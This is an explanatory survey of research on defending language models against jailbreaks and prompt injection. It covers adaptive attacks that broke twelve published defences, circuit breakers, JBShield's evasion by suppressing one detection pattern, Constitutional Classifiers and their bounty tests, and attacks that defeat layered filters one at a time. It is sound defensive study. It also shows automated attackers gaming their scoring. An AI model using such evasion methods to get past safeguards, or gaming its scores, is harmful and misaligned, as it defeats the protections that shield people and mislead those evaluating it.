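Researchers have proposed many ways to stop a model from giving harmful answers without removing what it knows, and their papers often report attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each of twelve published defences with a method suited to it, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

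Most of the original papers had tested their defences in one of two ways. Some used a static attack set. Others ran a general attack such as GCG or TAP with its usual settings and a modest budget. Neither test is adaptive. Meta-SecAlign, for example, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its developers reported a 2 percent success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, travel bookings and similar tasks. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96 percent of the time. (AI agents have since written attack algorithms aimed at the same model.)

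A newer benchmark shows a similar gap. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, but between 8.3 and 19.0 percent of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds and could see earlier replies. Some of this increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation, since at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each would succeed about 14 percent of the time. The agents also had very different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 percent on GPT-5.4, although Opus resisted attacks slightly better overall.

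### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising inputs and uses them to decide what to propose next. GCG, GPTFuzzer and PAIR also fit this description.

The gradient attacker is GCG, which needs white-box access. The researchers used it on only one defence, RPO, and say gradient methods for text are still unreliable.

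The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It writes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, making up to five attempts per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each request, or up to 160 attempts, and adjusted the attacker's weights to favour attacks that scored well. Unlike PAIR's attacker, it therefore improves through training. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

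The search attacker is a genetic algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads selected earlier attempts and their results and writes new variants, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps several separate populations and saves the best attacks of different lengths and styles, so that the search doesn't narrow to variants of one early success. Each search had a limit of 800 queries.

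The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with \$20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so people had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

Automated attackers sometimes raise their score without achieving anything. In one test, the attacker had to make a model output a certain phrase, and it learned to repeat the phrase many times in its prompt because models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked by hand that successful attacks weren't exploiting the scoring.

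### The twelve defences

The study sorts the defences into four groups. The table gives the highest attack success rate against each defence, in percent. For defences tested on several models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which is for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Group | Defence | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 99 |
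| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | 95 |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a string that makes refusal more likely | 98 |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Disrupts the internal activity behind harmful replies | 100 |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100 |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Does the same for a larger model, tested here as an agent | 96 |
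| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | 90 |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | 94 |
| Filter | PIGuard | Classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | 71 |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90 |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data | over 80 |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 95 |

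The researchers tested only RPO and circuit breakers as defences against jailbreaks. The other ten tests concerned prompt injection, where the attacker wants the model to abandon its user's task. A model can fail such a test without producing anything it was trained to refuse, so the study provides much less evidence about refusal than twelve jailbreak tests would. The results also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers mostly used each original paper's test. Data Sentinel's figure, for instance, is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

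Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and similar designs, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and they wouldn't help against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. But they show that some prompt injection defences can hold, though they restrict what the agent can do.

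PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters. The search succeeded 71 percent of the time when PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 49 and 64 percent with three other models. However, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will stop some attacks just because it blocks so much, and we can't tell how well PIGuard would resist attacks if its threshold were loose enough for everyday use.

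MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B even when the attacker didn't know. When the researchers described the defence to the attacker, it wrote instructions that applied only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

The results also depended on the model under attack. Against GPT-5 Mini, the static attacks never worked. The search succeeded 75 percent of the time without a defence and 47 percent of the time with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, though they didn't test this.

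### People compared with the automated search

The human competitors and the search attacker had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model. The search succeeded on 69 percent of these within its 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded on every one.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rather unfair to the search. Hundreds of people may have tried a given scenario, while the search had one run, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. One automated run was therefore about as good as a capable individual, and the perfect score came from having many people try.

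Most human submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1 percent succeeded without MELON and only 0.4 percent with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8 percent) than without it (9.3 percent). A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so this difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they'd had. The same factors could have affected the MELON result, but the drop is large enough to suggest that MELON made successful attacks harder to find.

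### Computing power and detector scores

One objection to the study is that real attackers rarely have so much computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence that takes a lot of computing power to break is still insecure if an attacker can obtain that much. Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation, but breaking a good cipher would take more than any existing technology can deliver.

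For prompt injection, the attacks needed few queries anyway. Successful searches against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took between 14 and 46, depending on the defence. Meta-SecAlign raised the typical number from 14, for the ordinary Llama model, to 37, which is a real improvement but would hardly delay a determined attacker. The objection is stronger for the two jailbreak defences, since few outsiders could train a language model to attack each system they target.

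Another objection is that the search had access to each filter's confidence score. A commercial service would probably hide this score, depriving the attacker of a useful signal. The researchers' general answer is Kerckhoffs's rule, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. An attacker could also get scores from a private copy of Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard or PIGuard, which are all available to download.

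The best evidence on this point comes from the competition, where participants produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting without being told whether a defence was present. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because filters stop careless or unskilled attackers. Their study did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks of its own models.

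### RPO: an optimised string that protects the model

RPO, or Robust Prompt Optimization, turns GCG's search to defence. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, looked for 20 tokens that a company could add after every user's message to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. If $p$ is this string and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of jailbreaks, they wanted to solve

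$$\min_p\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}^*, p), \qquad \text{where } \tilde{x}^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}, p).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ is the token-forcing loss, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}$ is the negative log probability of a safe reply. The program finds the jailbreak that works best against the current string, then changes the string to resist it. It generates new GCG and PAIR attacks every 50 steps but keeps the same handwritten jailbreaks throughout.

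On JailbreakBench, the string cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50 to 6 percent, and no attack worked on Llama-2-7B. The string helped much less on HarmBench, which included attacks and kinds of request that the search hadn't used. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 48.0 to 29.6 percent on Vicuna-13B, and only from 19.2 to 15.7 percent on GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on Vicuna with the string already in place, in which GCG succeeded 1 percent of the time and PAIR 20 percent. The researchers acknowledged that the method usually falls short of full robustness.

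Nasr and colleagues then attacked RPO on HarmBench and succeeded 96 percent of the time with gradients and 98 percent with reinforcement learning. The same kinds of attack worked with and without RPO's string.

GCG's 96 percent success rate here is surprising, given that it managed only 1 percent in the defenders' own adaptive test. In Zhou and colleagues' HarmBench results, ordinary GCG succeeded on at most 66 percent of requests even when the model had no defence. The 96 percent must therefore partly reflect a more thorough attack or a more vulnerable model, as well as the weakness of RPO. Either way, the defenders' result was a poor guide to what GCG could do.

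### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins, which is why a compliant opening is so damaging. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to interrupt harmful answers at any point. Andy Zou, who had also led the work on GCG, and his colleagues argued that countless prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through certain internal states to write one. If training disrupts those states, the defender doesn't have to anticipate the prompts.

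The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy with a small number of added weights. They used two collections of text. One contained harmful material $x_s$, and the other contained material $x_r$ that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and proper refusals. With $h$ for the internal activity of the original model and $h'$ for that of the copy, the two losses are

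$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_s$ therefore pushes the copy's activity on harmful text away from the original's until the two are unrelated. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps its activity on everything else close to the original's. Training starts with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ and gradually shifts until both losses count equally.

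Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so training on complete harmful conversations might have changed only its refusals. To avoid this, the researchers often removed the request and kept only the harmful reply. This trained the model on the states it would be in after its refusal had failed.

If the bookshop's chatbot had circuit breakers against giving away endings, a customer might still get it to begin "The murderer is", but it would then probably produce nonsense or a refusal instead of a name. In one example with a harmful opening already supplied, the internal activity of the Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers differed from the original model's before it had written a word of its own.

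Zou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using HarmBench requests. They compared it with R2D2, the Mistral model that HarmBench's makers had trained against GCG. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
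| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Harmful opening supplied | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Altered input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

Llama 3's score on a standard conversation test fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. Attacks on a further version called Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other controls, succeeded 0.8 percent of the time on average. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where they said the method generalised to powerful unseen attacks.

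Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on existing attacks. This isn't quite right, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful replies and presented not having to train against specific attacks as the method's main advantage. The later tests therefore show whether working on the model's internal states frees a defender from having to keep up with new attacks.

### What later tests of circuit breakers found

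The first challenge came within weeks, in Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Zou and colleagues had included an attack on input embeddings, which directly adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt instead of choosing real tokens. Schwinn and Geisler thought the reported success rates were suspiciously low, because such attacks have no limits and normally succeed every time.

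They switched to a more reliable optimiser and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. This raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 9.6 to 51.7 percent. They then sampled 20 replies during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, which brought the rate to 100 percent on both models.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. It requires the model's weights, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for testing commercial systems. They recommend it mainly for checking claims that seem too good to be true. Their result disproved one row of the table, but left open whether an attacker who could only send prompts would do better than before.

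Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, returned to ordinary tokens. Because a model can say the target phrase and still not comply, they argued, attacks that rely on it make models look safer than they are. They replaced the target phrase with the harmfulness of the model's actual replies:

$$\tilde{x}^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[R(y)\big],$$

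where $R(y)$ is a judge's score for the reply $y$. The attacker samples a few replies and shifts the prompt to make the more harmful ones likelier. A reply can count as progress whatever words it begins with.

With this objective, GCG's success rate on the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 rose from 2 to 23 percent. The abstract gives 50 percent, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the ordinary Llama 3. For those requests, the attack used the ordinary model's harmful replies as a starting point. The same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the results, which may have inflated both figures. The defended model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

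People did better. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes for a request, and up to three could try it. A success had to pass a human reviewer and then GPT-4o. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, on the three models they could download. The success rates on 240 HarmBench requests, in percent, were:

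| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | not run | not run |

DERTA trains a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, much like the recovery training that Qi and colleagues tried. Cygnet resisted nearly every attack in Zou and colleagues' tests, but human attackers broke it more often than the simpler circuit-breaker model. A ranking based on automated attacks would have put the two models in the wrong order.

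Successful attacks on circuit breakers took an average of about 14 minutes. Over 90 percent of all successful conversations had more than one turn, and some testers built up to the harmful request through questions that seemed innocent by themselves. Zou and colleagues had not claimed to prevent multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing people with programs, since the people had several turns and could change the temperature, while some of the programs had access to the model's weights. The results still matter for deployment because chatbots hold conversations of several turns.

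Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker succeeded against circuit breakers on 100 percent of HarmBench requests. Repetition alone probably can't explain this, because Best-of-N had broken the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 on only 52 percent of requests, even with up to 10,000 attempts each. HarmBench also counts poor answers as successes, so the answers would not necessarily all have helped a criminal. Circuit breakers made standard attacks fail far more often, but the result contradicts the claim that they generalise to powerful unseen attacks.

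### Attacks fixed in advance and attacks made during training

Nasr and colleagues draw a distinction from research on image classifiers. Suppose the bookshop collects a thousand prompts that have made its chatbot give away endings, and trains it to refuse them all. In symbols, it minimises the model's error $L$ over a fixed set $S$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x' \in S} L(\theta, x'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The prompts in $S$ worked on the old chatbot. The new one will have other weaknesses, and nothing in the training looks for them.

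Adversarial training in the strict sense searches for new attacks after every update or every few updates:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L(\theta, x')\Big].$$

The inner maximum depends on the current weights, so whenever the chatbot learns to refuse one kind of prompt, the attacker looks for another that still works. For image classifiers, this was the only kind of training on attacks that gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in $\mathcal{A}$. The main difficulty with language models is the time the inner search takes, since GCG is slow and training needs many suffixes.

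R2D2's developers kept updating the GCG suffixes during training, and its results follow the pattern that the formula suggests. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, GCG succeeded on 7.8 percent of requests to R2D2, a lower rate than against the Mistral model with circuit breakers. But PAIR, whose prompts do not resemble GCG suffixes, succeeded on 59.9 percent. R2D2 also scored 6.0 on the conversation test, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary Mistral model, although their training differed in other ways too. Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on every request to R2D2 after they changed the structure of the prompt.

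*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied R2D2's method to three vulnerable small models, training them against Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack. The average attack success rate fell from 58 to 10 percent. The attack used in training no longer worked at all, and AutoDAN and several suffix attacks had little success. PAIR still succeeded 21 percent of the time, and the training made almost no difference to Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns.

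Latent adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. It disturbs the model's internal activity during training to make a harmful reply more likely, and trains the model to behave safely despite the disturbance. Internal activity is continuous, so gradient descent can find the disturbance in a few steps. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) combined this method with other safety training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model did at least as well as one trained with R2D2's method on all but one measure. Training it took less than 1/700 as many passes through the network and about 1/36 of the processor time.

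That saving makes training against fresh attacks much more practical, but the training still doesn't cover every kind of attack. When Li and colleagues tested a model with latent adversarial training, their six automated attacks together succeeded on only 10 percent of requests, while people succeeded on 75 percent. Disturbing the model's internal activity presumably covers more kinds of attack than training on GCG suffixes does, but apparently not attacks that develop over a conversation.

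RPO also generated attacks during its search, so generating them isn't enough to make a defence robust. RPO refreshed the attacks only every 50 steps and could change only 20 tokens of the prompt, which left the model's weights, and any weaknesses in them, unchanged.

### The 2026 retest of JBShield

JBShield detects attacks by measuring how strongly a prompt activates two patterns in a model's internal activity, one associated with harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks. It raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that in some settings on Llama-3-8B, GCG never succeeded, even with an objective altered to weaken the harmful-request pattern and strengthen the jailbreak pattern.

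Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker needs to suppress only one of the two patterns. They changed GCG's objective so that the suffix weakened the model's refusal direction and kept the harmful-request pattern below its threshold. The jailbreak pattern remained active, but that alone didn't trigger an alarm. Across five configurations, the attack evaded the detector and got a harmful reply 46.2 percent of the time on average, and 53.4 percent in the best case. Against the full version of JBShield, which also adjusts the model's internal activity when it detects an attack, the attack succeeded up to 30.7 percent of the time. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't fix the problem.

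The successful suffixes had a side effect. They left the refusal direction at unusual levels across the model's layers, unlike those of either harmless prompts or plain harmful ones. Derya and Sunar built a replacement defence that records 15 such measurements as a vector $z$ and calculates how far it lies from normal prompts:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector for a group of normal prompts and $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary together. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, is large when a combination of values is unusual, even if each value is ordinary by itself. An attacker now has to weaken the refusal direction enough to get an answer while keeping all 15 measurements looking normal, and these aims conflict.

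Derya and Sunar then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than most defences get, but the evidence is still limited. Derya and Sunar note that other researchers have got past detectors that apply the same distance to a model's raw internal activity. RPO and JBShield also had low attack success rates in adaptive tests by their own developers, and both did much worse when somebody else designed the attack.

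## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a deployed model

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can have other models check the conversations, instead of relying only on the chatbot to refuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first published in January 2025, are language models that read users' messages and Claude's replies, and cut off exchanges that look dangerous. An attacker who gets past Claude's refusals still has to get the answer past the classifiers. Anthropic has paid people to attack several versions, so there is more evidence about how well they work than there is for most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

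### Why the target is universal jailbreaks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks of Claude rather than every harmful answer. They define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in one field. The fields were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

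The researchers were mainly worried about people without scientific training. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a correct instruction from a plausible mistake, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use. As an illustration, the researchers used their most successful tester, who got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of $N$ steps, the chance of getting all of them would be $0.6^N$, or 0.6 percent for ten steps. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker could look up some of the missing ones elsewhere, but the calculation shows why a filter can be useful even if some harmful answers get through.

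A filter that only has to recognise a few subjects is also less disruptive to users, because it can let most conversations through.

### From written rules to trained filters

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals and block help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add model-generated attacks. The allowed categories matter because a filter trained only on harmful chemistry might block all chemistry. When a new danger comes up, researchers can change the rules and generate new examples.

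Sharma and colleagues used this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the reply as Claude writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Both classifiers respond to the meaning of a text, whereas a perplexity filter measures only how odd the text looks.

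Let $x_{1:T}$ be a reply of $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training the output classifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(x_{1:T}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t})\big).$$

The first term is the standard next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from its original training. The second penalises wrong estimates at each position in the reply.

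This can make the classifier's scores uncertain on harmless text. Suppose the bookshop puts such a filter on its chatbot. One reply summarises the plot and then names the murderer, and another gives the same summary and stops. The first counts as harmful from its opening word and the second as harmless throughout, so the classifier learns to give the summary an uncertain score, even though the summary doesn't reveal the murderer. Anthropic dealt with this problem in the next version.

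### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to test a prototype, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. Participants could earn up to \$15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. A language model graded each answer using a checklist for that question, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as a model without safeguards would give.

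None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to cover items on the checklist. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered. A real attacker could also have used this fault, so the software around a classifier needs testing too.

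The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, which was a serious drawback. As with PIGuard, part of its success may have come simply from blocking so much.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, many more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested it automatically on a large collection of jailbreak prompts, including kinds they had kept out of the training data. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, the prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 percent with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The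 classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

These results come from two different systems, although people often quote them together. One withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks but was too strict to use. The other was lenient enough and needed little enough compute to be practical, but it had been tested only on a fixed set of attacks.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four participants passed all eight levels, all of them in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of \$55,000.

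The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and patch any weakness those people found. But a determined group could work for much longer than a week. The outcome fits a defence that makes universal jailbreaks rare and hard to develop without eliminating them.

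### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for weaknesses in the older design. An important one was that the output classifier checked replies without the user's request, although a reply can look harmless alone and dangerous alongside the request. Attacks that got past the filters made Claude less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent, one to 49 percent and the other to 32.3 percent. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced Claude's capability less.

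The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. This increased the computation the safeguards needed by half. To reduce it, they added a lightweight classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to the more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing time but doesn't block the reply.

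In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that Claude produces anyway. If $\psi_t$ is that activity at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe is suspicious, which happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a separate classifier also reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores.

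During training, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm by itself. They also weight each position in the text by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. This solves the problem of the plot summary. Suppose the probe gives the summary a score of −3, meaning a 5 percent chance of harm, and the later part of the reply a score of 3, meaning 95 percent. With $\tau = 1$, each token in the later part counts about 400 times as much as each token in the summary. The probe can therefore treat the summary as harmless at almost no penalty. If it gives a high score to part of a harmless reply, that mistake gets a large weight too.

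Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system, with eight target questions for each. An answer counted only if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak was classed as high-risk if it produced such answers to more than five of the questions, and as universal if it produced them for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused, percent | Relative cost |
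|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The savings are very large. The final system costs about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design, and it refuses one request in 2,000. (Most of the apparent improvement on the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 isn't due to the new design, since the older one refused only 0.073 percent in this comparison.)

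The evidence that it is also more robust is weaker. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system but made far fewer attempts than on the older design. If the two were equally easy to break, a test of that size would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12 percent of the time, and no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed during testing.

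The zero for the two-stage system comes from the paid programme. Expert testers outside it did find universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work with leading developers, Xander Davies similarly reports that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, but that the attacks had become much harder.

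### Whether layers fail independently

The usual argument for several layers is that an attack has to get past all of them. If the model's own refusals, the input filter and the output filter each independently miss one attack in ten, one in a thousand gets through. On a sample of the prompts from Anthropic's first programme, attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time on Claude alone, 2 percent with an input classifier and 0.5 percent with both classifiers.

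Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may well have the same blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Layers that work in different ways therefore seem to be more effective than several of the same kind.

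Layers that miss different attacks can still all fail if an attacker targets each one in turn. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a guarded system from open models, with one filter for inputs and another for outputs. Their strongest ordinary attack, which rephrases requests persuasively, never succeeded on ClearHarm, the collection of plainly harmful requests. When they targeted the layers in turn, they succeeded 71 percent of the time. An attack they developed on a similar system, without interacting with the target, succeeded 33 percent of the time.

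Layered filters are easier to defeat when an attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, because the attacker can then work on one layer at a time. Similarly, three combination locks with a thousand settings each have a billion combinations, but a thief who can tell when each lock opens needs at most 3,000 tries. The attacker in the main experiment could see which layer had blocked a request. A company can hide that information, and the 33 percent result shows that doing so helps but isn't enough.

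McKenzie and colleagues had set their filters to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, which should have favoured the defence. But the guarded model was small, and the filters were general-purpose models given a few examples in their instructions, not specially trained classifiers. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same approach would work on Claude or GPT-5. The experiment does show that a developer can't estimate the strength of a layered system by multiplying its parts' failure rates under ordinary attacks.

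### Deployed safeguards in 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, compared the leading closed models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them in 1,000 random ways, and an experienced tester put together another 500 combinations. The researchers counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. This criterion is looser than Anthropic's.

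| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over \$14,000 |

The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type with known defences. OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses a first filter that needs little compute and triggers a second that needs more.

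Even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as 0.3 percent. With over a hundred million valid combinations, that means many could still work. The automatic judges also missed about 24 percent of the successes that people identified, while wrongly flagging only 2 percent of failures as successes. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adjusts to the model's replies. They cite the expense, and note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

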